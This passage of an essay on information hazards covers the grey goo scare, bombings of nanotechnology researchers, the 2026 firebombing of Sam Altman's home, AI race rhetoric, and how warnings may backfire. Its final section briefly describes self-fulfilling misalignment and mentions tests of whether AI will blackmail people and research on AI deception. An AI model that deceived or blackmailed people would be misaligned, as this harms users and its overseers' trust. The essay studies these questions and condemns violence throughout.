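The negotiators kept most of the House's sentence about feasibility but inserted the words "molecular self-assembly for". In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves through their own attractions, as soap molecules do in water, without a machine putting them in place. The New Atlantis complained that the change made the study useless because scientists had already achieved self-assembly. That is a little too strong, since a committee could still usefully ask how complex a device anyone could make this way, although this was no longer Drexler's question.

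Several of Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented mainstream nanotechnology companies. Its president, F. Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed them as "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" who had invented a conspiracy. But The New Atlantis reports that another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed.

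If that report is right, the Alliance lobbied to have the study removed. It is harder to establish why, or whether its request made the difference, because neither the bill nor the Act includes reasons for the change. The companies may have feared that an official study would link their products with grey goo in people's minds. They may equally have wanted to keep money and attention away from a rival idea, or have thought the study a waste of time.

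Simple panic about grey goo does not explain the surviving text well. Congress kept self-replicating machines and their release into the environment in the list of safety topics, and moved up the deadline for that study. Legislators who wanted to avoid the whole subject would have deleted those lines first. The surviving text required the Academy to advise on the safety of self-replicating machines without explicitly instructing it to find out whether anyone could build them.

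The scare also did not reduce the money that Congress was willing to authorise. For 2005, the House bill would have authorised $784.5 million across five agencies, and the Act authorised $809.8 million. For 2006, the figures were $864 million and about $890 million. The Act authorised almost $3.7 billion over four years. The field as a whole did very well, and if the warning harmed anyone, it was the small group who worked on molecular manufacturing.

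The National Academies printed the instruction to study self-assembly in their 2006 review, but the committee also questioned experts on molecular manufacturing and examined the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Although the committee did not accept the calculations as a reliable basis for prediction, Drexler welcomed the review as the first competent judgment in twenty years and noted that the committee recommended funding experiments that could test such models. The change in the law therefore did not prevent an expert assessment, but the committee did not have to produce the timetable and research agenda that the House had wanted.

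### Manufacturing without self-replication

In June 2004 Drexler tried to permanently separate his proposal from grey goo. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that manufacturing with molecular precision does not require free-floating replicators, and that simple robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would be more practical. An arm removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket. The factory itself would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need a supply of purified chemicals.

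The word "exponential" in the paper's title refers to Drexler's factories, which could still make more factories if someone supplied the materials and instructions. In *Nanosystems*, he had estimated one doubling in a little under three hours, a rate at which a single factory could become 256 in a day. The paper removed the need for a machine that copies itself without supervision, but production could still grow very fast.

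Phoenix and Drexler's main concern was deliberate abuse of nanotechnology. A country could use factories based on it to make powerful weapons in unprecedented quantities, which might start an arms race or a war. They accepted that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, but thought one was very unlikely to be built by accident because it would take a deliberate and difficult engineering effort.

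Their correction could also be misread. The press release's headline stated that Drexler had slain grey goo "myths", although its text described the machines as theoretically possible. Drexler quotes a *Sydney Morning Herald* report that had him saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, warning of a far more serious danger from weapons. The reporter had apparently taken a statement about one risk to be about all of them. Years after the correction, people who bombed nanotechnology researchers in Mexico still invoked grey goo in their statements.

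In the same article, Drexler said that in hindsight he would still have described the risks, since he thought it irresponsible to promote the benefits alone. But he would have chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he expected would have drawn less attention. He would also have started describing desktop factories sooner, so that readers pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm of bugs.

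The longer name would have changed the message as well as the tone. It makes clear that someone would have to build the replicator on purpose, while "grey goo" suggests an accidental spill. Even if the longer name had become just as famous, it might have prevented that common misreading.

Drexler could not control what novelists did with his ideas, but he could have published a plain correction much earlier, and this is his second regret. He had described factories of this kind in *Nanosystems* in 1992, but that was a technical book full of mathematics, and the paper that directly addressed grey goo came twelve years later. Until then, the public had the vivid version from 1986 and very little to replace it.

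### Whether fear caused the neglect

Drexler gave his fullest explanation in 2006. Popular stories had mixed his proposal with nonsense about monstrous nanobugs, and researchers who worked on particles and coatings disliked the association and blamed him. They responded by dismissing both the proposal and the stories as nonsense. This had some success in calming fears and false hopes, and the convenient message became a consensus among the people who controlled funding. The organisers of the national programme then deliberately invited no speakers on molecular manufacturing and spent nothing on it. He wrote that the subject became "taboo" in the United States for a decade.

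On this account, besides the lost research, the risk of an arms race got little attention because people who had declared the technology impossible could hardly discuss how to control it. Drexler had warned Smalley in 2003 that falsely calling the technology impossible to calm the public would eventually fail and expose scientists to a backlash.

Parts of this account are well supported. Smalley linked the scare to the fate of the national programme, and the Alliance reportedly lobbied against the study. Modzelewski compared the claims of one of Drexler's allies to the delusions of a drunk, and such ridicule can discourage careful researchers from working on a subject, an effect close to Bostrom's signaling hazard. However, the claim that officials deliberately excluded molecular manufacturing from the programme comes mainly from Drexler himself, who had an obvious interest in the matter.

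The dates are a problem for him. A taboo that had lasted a decade by 2006 would have begun around 1996, before Joy's essay, *Prey* and the national programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, an interview from 1997, mentions "fat fingers and sticky fingers", so scientists did not invent the technical objection in response to the panic of the early 2000s. The book itself had already alarmed some people by 1997, so fear may have played a part from the start, but Joy's essay and *Prey* cannot have caused the original scepticism.

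Some critics accepted that molecular machines are possible. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones agreed that such machines can work, because living cells are full of them. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no clear violation of physical law, but he had practical doubts. At the molecular scale, surfaces attract each other strongly and heat keeps everything jiggling, which could easily stop a design based on shrunken gears and bearings from working. Many essential parts remained "black boxes", and even supporters disagreed about how to get from existing tools to the first working system. Jones concluded that the proposal would be very much harder to carry out than its supporters thought.

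This position differs greatly from Smalley's "never", and it would have done little to calm anyone because it leaves open the possibility of long-term danger. Jones seems simply to have judged the engineering unpromising. If many other scientists reached the same view, much of the neglect can be explained without fear.

Another possibility is that many researchers did not know Drexler's work. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, wrote in the comments on Jones's post that very few researchers in the field had read Drexler's books. He said that at a recent workshop of scientists who worked on nanoscale problems, most knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond "the 'grey goo' mythology". Moriarty was replying to the claim that Drexler had inspired the field, but his account also partly supports Drexler's complaint. The scare had become the only thing many scientists knew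 about Drexler, and few people will read a difficult technical book by someone they associate with science fiction.

Moriarty also knew of no group anywhere that was trying to demonstrate the basic steps in *Nanosystems*. Drexler described the taboo as mainly American. If American politics had been the chief obstacle, laboratories in Europe or Asia could have moved ahead, but Moriarty, who worked in Britain, saw no sign that they had. This suggests that the chief obstacle was the difficulty of the work, though not conclusively, because the popular image of grey goo had also spread abroad. Prince Charles, for example, had expressed concern about nanotechnology.

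The practical objections of Jones and Moriarty are good reasons not to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on building molecular factories, but much weaker reasons for refusing to study whether they are feasible. A committee's report costs very little compared with a $3.7 billion programme, and even a modest chance that the technology was feasible would have made an answer worth having. The New Atlantis similarly argued that critics who thought Drexler's ideas were fantasies should welcome a chance to disprove them. Commercial or political worries explain opposition to the study better than doubts about the chemistry do.

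No one can say how much further molecular manufacturing would have got without the words "grey goo". The book that frightened people also drew people into the field, and Smalley himself wrote that reading it in 1991 had started his journey in nanotechnology.

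## Fear of catastrophe and attacks on researchers

In 2011, a Mexican group called Individuals Tending Towards Savagery sent bombs to universities because of their work on nanotechnology, and its statements mentioned grey goo. In 2026, a man who had written about human extinction allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. After each attack, some people blamed those who had warned about the technology.

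### The bombs in Mexico

On 8 August 2011, Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education in Mexico City, received a shoebox-sized parcel with a label saying he had won an award. He took it to the office of a colleague, the robotics researcher Alejandro Aceves López, where a pipe bomb inside it exploded, according to *Armed Resistance*, a report for *Nature* (Phillips, 2012). Metal pierced one of Aceves's lungs, and doctors could not remove a fragment close to his heart. Herrera had burns to his legs and a burst eardrum. Police said that only part of the dynamite had gone off and that the full charge could have destroyed the building.

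Accounts differ on who opened the parcel. Phillips writes that Herrera asked Aceves to open it. But Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* (2011) quotes Herrera's brother Gerardo, a physicist, who wrote within weeks of the attack that Armando had opened it himself while Aceves sat nearby. Either way, Aceves, who had the worst injuries, worked on robotics, and the parcel was not addressed to him.

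The group had already claimed responsibility for two bombs sent that spring to the head of engineering and nanotechnology at another university. One of the bombs wounded a security guard. In December, another package burned a teacher's hand in Pachuca.

The attacks frightened researchers but don't seem to have slowed the field. At least ten campuses received bomb threats, and some universities brought in sniffer dogs and identity checks. But Miguel Méndez Rojas, a nanotechnology coordinator in Puebla, told Phillips that enrolment in Mexico's nanotechnology programmes had risen from 500 students in 2011 to 800 in 2012.

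### Misreading and hostility in the bombers' texts

The day after the August bombing, the group published a 5,500-word text attacking nanotechnology. The group said it had chosen Herrera because he directed the institute's technology-transfer centre, and it listed five more researchers there as targets.

The group's clearest misreading concerns grey goo. Drexler had described a self-replicating machine that nobody knew how to build, while the Mexican laboratories did "nanotechnology" in the newer and broader sense. Méndez Rojas, for example, was developing nanomaterials to treat cancer and running simple toxicology tests on nanoparticles. Stopping such work would do almost nothing to prevent self-replicating machines. Neither Drexler nor Joy had called for violence.

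It is hard to trace how the idea reached the bombers. Mexican intelligence services noticed that the bombers' texts were full of references to English-language works that had probably never appeared in Spanish, so the bombers may have read some of the original warnings. The idea may also have reached them through the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had taken up the issue of grey goo and wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Some Mexican scientists accused the group of stoking fear. Its Latin America director, Silvia Ribeiro, denied any link to the bombers, condemned them and complained that their attacks helped the industry by polarising the debate.

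The bombers also warned of "nanocontamination", meaning environmental harm from nanotechnology. This fear had a better basis, since Phillips reports that most nanotechnology researchers accept that parts of their work raise legitimate environmental, health and safety concerns. Understanding those concerns does not give a reader a reason to send a bomb.

Much of the rest was hostility to modern technology in general. The August text ended by blaming any environmental catastrophe on technology and civilisation as a whole. Mexico's eco-anarchist groups had begun about a decade earlier by blowing up bank machines, and around 2008 some of them came to believe that industrial civilisation must be dismantled. Individuals Tending Towards Savagery sent an incendiary device to Greenpeace Mexico, which it considered too soft. Someone with these beliefs would object even to nanotechnology that worked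 safely. A better explanation of grey goo might have changed the group's choice of target, but it would probably not have made its members peaceful.

Manifestos are also weak evidence of motive. Jack Levin, a criminologist quoted in Physics Today, argued that bombers write them mainly to justify their violence and present themselves as heroes. He thought personal pathology drove such people as much as politics or opposition to science. If he is right, the bombers may have decided to attack before they collected frightening claims about nanotechnology.

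### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. Around 5 a.m. police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

Prosecutors allege that he carried out the attack and had travelled to California to kill Altman. In the affidavit attached to the federal *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Alexis Villalobos wrote that the defendant struck the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers reported finding incendiary devices, kerosene and a three-part document on him. The first part, "Your Last Warning", stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of AI executives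 and investors. The second was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. The first carries five to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The office said it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant had acted to change public policy or coerce officials. Local News Matters reported that California prosecutors charged him separately with offences including two counts of attempted murder and attempted arson.

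Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, has called the case "a property crime, at best", which suggests the main dispute will be over his intent and state of mind. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

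On 8 July, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Ward said her client was in acute psychosis during the alleged attack. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at the time.

### The suspect's writings and contacts

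Moreno-Gama published six long posts online between January and March 2026. In "A Eulogy for Man", which The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes at length, he compared the arrival of advanced AI to a stronger civilisation conquering a weaker one. He blamed the decision to build it on "a few insecure men at the top". He ended the essay by urging readers to follow the spirit of two figures, the Warrior, who will kill for his ideas, and the Martyr, who will die for them.

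His other statements were less consistent. He talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. But he also said in a podcast interview that people should exhaust all peaceful means first. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that he changed from a contented ChatGPT user into a self-described "crusader" because he read critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone on Earth.

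If that account is right, he understood Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction, which Yudkowsky means literally, though other experts dispute it. Any error more likely lay in beliefs he added, such as that a few men control the outcome and that killing one of them would change it. This resembles Bostrom's ideological hazard. If the defence can establish psychosis, even that explanation would be too simple.

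His links to campaign groups were slight. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, runs a Discord chat server that anyone can join. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages there in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He attended no events and had no role in the group. The investor Garry Tan's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026) nevertheless calls him a "PauseAI member", which is misleading at best.

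He also joined an online forum run by Stop AI, a separate protest group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says he stopped posting when it told him yes.

### The argument from extinction to violence

Tan called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed the campaign groups, made a similar but more careful claim to *Fortune*. She accepted that the campaigners had not advocated violence, but argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

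Besides this causal claim about warnings, some people make a logical one, that anyone who sincerely believed AI was about to kill everyone would have to use violence to stop it. They conclude that people who warn of extinction but attack nobody cannot really believe what they say. The post *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* rejects this argument, and its author is a counterexample, someone who believes in the risk and rejects violence.

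The logical claim depends on a premise that its supporters often leave out, that violence would make extinction less likely. That premise is doubtful because killing one chief executive would leave the company's engineers, computers and competitors in place. As one commenter on the post observed, violence might at best change who builds the technology first. It could also discredit the people who are asking for regulation.

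*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that even a deeply pessimistic person who cares only about consequences would have a very strong reason not to attack if violence raised the risk of extinction slightly. Suppose this person thinks the chance of extinction is already 98%, and violence would raise it to 99%. In a world of eight billion people, that one percentage point amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

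By the same arithmetic, however, violence that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so the reply depends entirely on whether violence raises or lowers that chance. One reader asked why the argument assumed attacks on researchers rather than on chip factories or computing centres, which would be harder to replace. *You can't trust violence* answers that attacks on property can escalate, damage a movement's reputation and injure people, especially when they involve arson.

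*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, by Yudkowsky, also argued that terrorism works less well than nonviolence. Commenters disputed the studies behind that claim. One suspected publication bias, because few academics would want to write or approve a paper showing that violent protest works. The same commenter added that successful violent groups can scare people out of calling them violent. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam likewise told CNN that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*).

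The case against violence is safer if it doesn't rest only on predictions about its effects. Murder is wrong even when the killer expects good results, and people considering it are poor judges of those results. Among thousands of frightened people, the one who attacks is likely to be the one who most overestimates what an attack can achieve.

### Condemnation and peaceful outlets

Campaign groups condemned the attack quickly. PauseAI did so without qualification, and the Future of Life Institute, its largest single funder, published *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) the same day, which called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". These statements show what the groups stand for, but not how the groups' warnings affect a listener who ignores the rest of the message.

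Stop AI's record is more troubling. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American sister organisation, told Goldman that she had earlier expelled him and his co-founder because they wanted to break the law while protesting.

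PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, in the newsletter Platformer, similarly argues that people who believe votes and laws can rein in AI companies are much less likely to turn to violence. The newsletter adds that OpenAI has fought attempts to regulate it.

This is plausible, but the two AI cases give it little direct support, because Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful groups and Kirchner had helped to start one. But nobody can count the people who went to a protest instead of doing something worse. When Stop AI refused to host talk of violence, Moreno-Gama left, and the group lost any chance to dissuade him. Allowing the talk would have been riskier, because others might have joined in.

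The warnings would continue even if campaigners stopped making them, because AI executives have made them too. Altman once described advanced AI as possibly the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and RealClearMarkets noted that the suspect's document closely resembled the language of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how to respond. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to treating all critics as "doomers", though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

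In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger thezvi condemned the attack while maintaining that AI will probably kill everyone. He expects it to become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats and attacks. That risk is a drawback of the warnings, even if they are accurate.

### What the cases can show about cause

Both cases drew attention because of an attack, so they don't show how many people heard the same warnings and did nothing. That number must be large. Barbara Harthorn, who studies public views of nanotechnology, tracked 125 environmental groups worldwide that had taken up the subject and found that most kept to ordinary questions of health and safety. Fear of AI is far more widespread than fear of nanotechnology, yet very few people have attacked anyone over it.

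Each case also has other possible explanations. In Mexico, Méndez Rojas pointed to poverty, political upheaval and widespread violence, including drug wars that had killed about 55,000 people since 2006. In Moreno-Gama's case, the other explanations include mental illness and Mangione's example. Anger about AI can also lead to violence without any talk of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers" after one was approved in his district.

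Altman's first reaction shows how easily people can settle on a cause. Before the suspect's writings became widely known, Altman linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of himself, which he had called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. The evidence since then points much more towards fear of extinction than towards the profile.

Weiss-Blatt's examples, the attack and the November lockdown, make her claim credible but don't measure the effect of extinction warnings. Measuring it directly would be extremely difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose that one in a million people who hadn't heard the warnings would commit such an attack in a given year, and that hearing them doubled the risk. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to spend a year following more than 20 million people who had heard the warnings and as many who had not.

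An experiment could more easily assign people at random to read differently worded warnings, then ask whether they approve of violence. It might show whether naming individual executives makes a warning more dangerous than describing an industry or the lack of a law. But it would measure only approval, and nearly everyone who says in a survey that violence is justified will never commit any.

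## How a warning can help bring about what it warns of

Very few people respond to a warning about a technology with violence, but more may respond by trying to build it. A claim that a machine would be immensely powerful can interest people who want that power, and a claim that a rival is close to building it can start a race. Warnings about AI, unlike warnings about nanotechnology, may also influence the technology directly, because AI systems learn from what people write about AI.

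### Interest in advanced nanotechnology

In 2022, Snodin argued against hyping advanced nanotechnology in public. He thought its effects could be very good or very bad and did not know which was more likely, so he saw value in waiting to learn more. Speeding up the work might be hard to reverse, because visible progress attracts interest and brings in researchers who make more progress. He tentatively concluded that acceleration is probably harmful. On this argument, even someone neutral about the technology has a reason not to promote it.

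The risk is an attention hazard, because the basic idea has been public since the 1980s. Snodin thought it would be fairly easy to increase attention noticeably because there was so little of it. He guessed that research aimed reasonably well at advanced nanotechnology received between $10 million and $100 million a year, most of it at Zyvex and Canadian Bank Note. One enthusiastic backer giving $50 million a year would therefore increase the total by 50% to 500%.

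Snodin considered it particularly undesirable to emphasise military uses, because this might steer development towards dangerous applications. An official who learns that molecular factories could make weapons cheaply has reason both to restrict the factories and to acquire them before others do. This creates a problem for anyone trying to describe the risks accurately. When Phoenix and Drexler played down grey goo in 2004, they named weapons and an arms race as the more serious danger, which is the emphasis that worried Snodin.

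Snodin gave no example of a warning that had sped up nanotechnology, and the field's history suggests that the effect is weak. *Engines of Creation* attracted some people to the field, but Snodin guessed that in 35 years researchers had made only about 10% of the progress needed for atomically precise manufacturing. The first steps have few commercial uses, so attention alone brings little funding. That could change if AI made those steps much cheaper.

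He did not recommend silence either. He wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years, when the effective altruism community had at most the equivalent of one half-time researcher working on it. Some of this work has to be done in sequence, so people who wait until the technology is close may not have time to do it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, is less sure in its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that the work needs to start now. It expects warning signs, such as companies forming around the technology, and it shares the concern that raising interest could do harm.

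As a compromise, Snodin suggested doing the research quietly. Funders could ask researchers not to share their work outside a trusted circle unless particular people approved. This reduces publicity without leaving the danger unstudied, but a small private group can also convince itself of a wrong conclusion. Snodin worried that strategy researchers might wrongly decide that faster progress was good and cause irreversible damage.

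### Safety advocates and the founding of AI companies

Some people believe this has already happened in AI, and that early advocates of AI safety helped create the companies they now fear. Their best-known evidence is a tweet from 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), in which Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly what "advanced AI" means here. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

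Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he has first-hand knowledge of that decision, though not of DeepMind's fundraising. But his tweet gives no details that anyone could check, and he posted it during a public quarrel. Smoking Robot presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's approaching end. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The blog post *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling Yudkowsky, since Yudkowsky has described crying alone at night after OpenAI was founded.

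Even if Altman was sincere, he was crediting Yudkowsky's influence, not specifically his warnings. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and others were at first optimistic about keeping future AI in line with human interests and only gradually became pessimistic. The founders may have responded to the early enthusiasm. Lawfare also reports that these circles were all inspired by Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity", a point at which machines smarter than people would change humanity's fate. People could have come across that idea without Yudkowsky.

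Showing that he accelerated AI would require evidence that the companies would otherwise have started later or with less money. The tweet gives a little evidence of this for DeepMind, because a project that hardly anyone will fund depends heavily on the few who help it. This makes it plausible that he accelerated AI, but it is far too little evidence to show that he did so "more than anyone else".

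The founding of Anthropic is a clearer case. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to start the company. Their decision makes sense if they expected others to build the technology anyway and thought a careful company should be among the leaders. It may have made AI safer, but their concern about the danger also led them to create another developer of advanced AI, in competition with OpenAI.

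If advocates had stayed silent, companies would probably still have pursued advanced AI eventually, because AI that can do human work is valuable whether or not anyone calls it dangerous, and fewer people would have studied how to control it. This argument is convincing for the 2020s, when American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and one more warning hardly adds to the interest. It is weaker for DeepMind's early years if Altman is right about how hard the money was to find. Silence might then have delayed development, though without the advocates' warnings few people would have used the extra time to work on safety.

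### The German atomic bomb

One side can start racing to build a technology because it wrongly believes that a rival is doing the same. The standard example is the fear of a German atomic bomb, which led many physicists to join the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Some key participants came to regret their work. The paper warns that the leaders of a government AGI project could also wrongly believe that a rival was close behind, and so take risks they would otherwise refuse.

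The bomb project also outlasted the fear that started it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. By then the project had factories, a large staff and a war with Japan to justify it.

The physicists weren't necessarily wrong to act, because leaving Hitler as the only leader with an atomic bomb would have been far worse than acting on a false belief. Even a modest chance of leaving him in that position could justify a large effort. The lesson is to keep checking the belief while the work goes on, and to decide in advance what to do if it proves false.

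Bostrom described how a country can harm itself by hurrying even when it knows it is ahead. Suppose weapons come in generations, and a country can keep secret only one generation beyond what its rivals have. If it invents two new generations, the details of one leak out and its rivals are again only one generation behind. The lead is no bigger than before, but both sides now have more destructive weapons. A country with overwhelming superiority in conventional weapons might therefore be unwise to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could.

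Bostrom added that some technologies may reach a point where further improvement is difficult. Everyone eventually reaches that point and the leader's advantage disappears, so a leader who hurries loses the advantage sooner. The leader's best policy would be to advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead.

This advice is hard to follow in AI, because a leader needs to know how far ahead it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. The advice also fails if one advance would give its owner permanent dominance, as many people in Washington believe AGI would, because the leader would then never have to worry about rivals catching up.

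### The story of a race with China

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitions for global leadership. But they thought both the rhetoric and the race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) went further, arguing that the perception of a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

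The perception spread anyway. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

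After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, three ideas became popular among American officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate permanently. People who worried about catastrophe helped bring such ideas into government. Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford, did some of the work that led to the 2022 controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, supported two of the think tanks that shaped policy. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as Transformer's article discloses.

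A claim that AGI could give its owner control of the world describes both a danger and a prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because several of its scientists later questioned their own race. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

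China's published plans don't describe the same race. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, which focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. The government had not centralized the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues agreed in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

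This evidence is good but not conclusive. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so their lower spending does not show what they would do with more chips. A government would also be unlikely to publish the details of a secret programme. It is reasonable to conclude that China was not running an AGI Manhattan Project, though it may start one later.

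Ambiguous events make such beliefs hard to correct. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many Americans called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites later analysis that found simple extrapolation from earlier models could have predicted R1's performance. By then, the White House adviser David Sacks had used R1 to justify lighter regulation at home, while several analysts had used it to argue for tighter export controls.

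Describing AI development as a race could also make it one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how American rhetoric could weaken the people in China most likely to resist a race. The rhetoric has not made talks impossible. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI.

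### When a belief about a rival changes the decision

A simple game shows how much can depend on what each side believes. The invented numbers below give the value of each combination of choices to one country, and the same values apply to its rival.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 8 | 4 |

If the chance that the rival is racing is *p*, being careful is worth 10 − 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8 − 4*p*, so being careful is better as long as *p* is below one third. Suppose officials put the chance at 20%, and then alarming reports raise their estimate to 50%. Racing becomes the better choice, although the rival has done nothing new. The rival sees the country speed up, reasons in the same way and starts to race too. Each ends up with 4 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had been careful, and the reports now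 look correct.

But if racing against a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice whatever the country believed about the rival. People who think the first owner of AGI will dominate for good hold a position close to this, so correcting their picture of China would not change their minds about racing.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a lone race for superintelligent AI risks being overtaken or starting a war, and that a hurried winner could lose control of its own AI, so winning may be worth less than it seems. A warning that AI may escape control should therefore discourage racing, whereas a warning that AI will bring supremacy encourages it. Many speakers give both warnings at once, and officials can act on one and ignore the other.

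If safety researchers had kept quiet about AGI, officials would still have heard about the race from companies that wanted contracts or looser rules. Transformer documents a great deal of such lobbying, including a campaign warning that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Officials would also have heard less about why they might want an agreement, and would have been unprepared if China did begin to race. Speakers can reduce the risk by explaining what the evidence shows about the rival, instead of leaving the audience to assume it is racing.

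### AI systems that learn from text about AI

In pretraining, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, its developers train it further to be helpful and safe. The pretraining text includes stories about murderous computers, news reports about tests of whether AI will blackmail people, and research on how AI might deceive people. A model that has learned from such text that AI systems deceive people might behave that way when someone tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment (misalignment is behaviour that goes against what the developers intended). An accurate warning could contribute to it just as a novel could.

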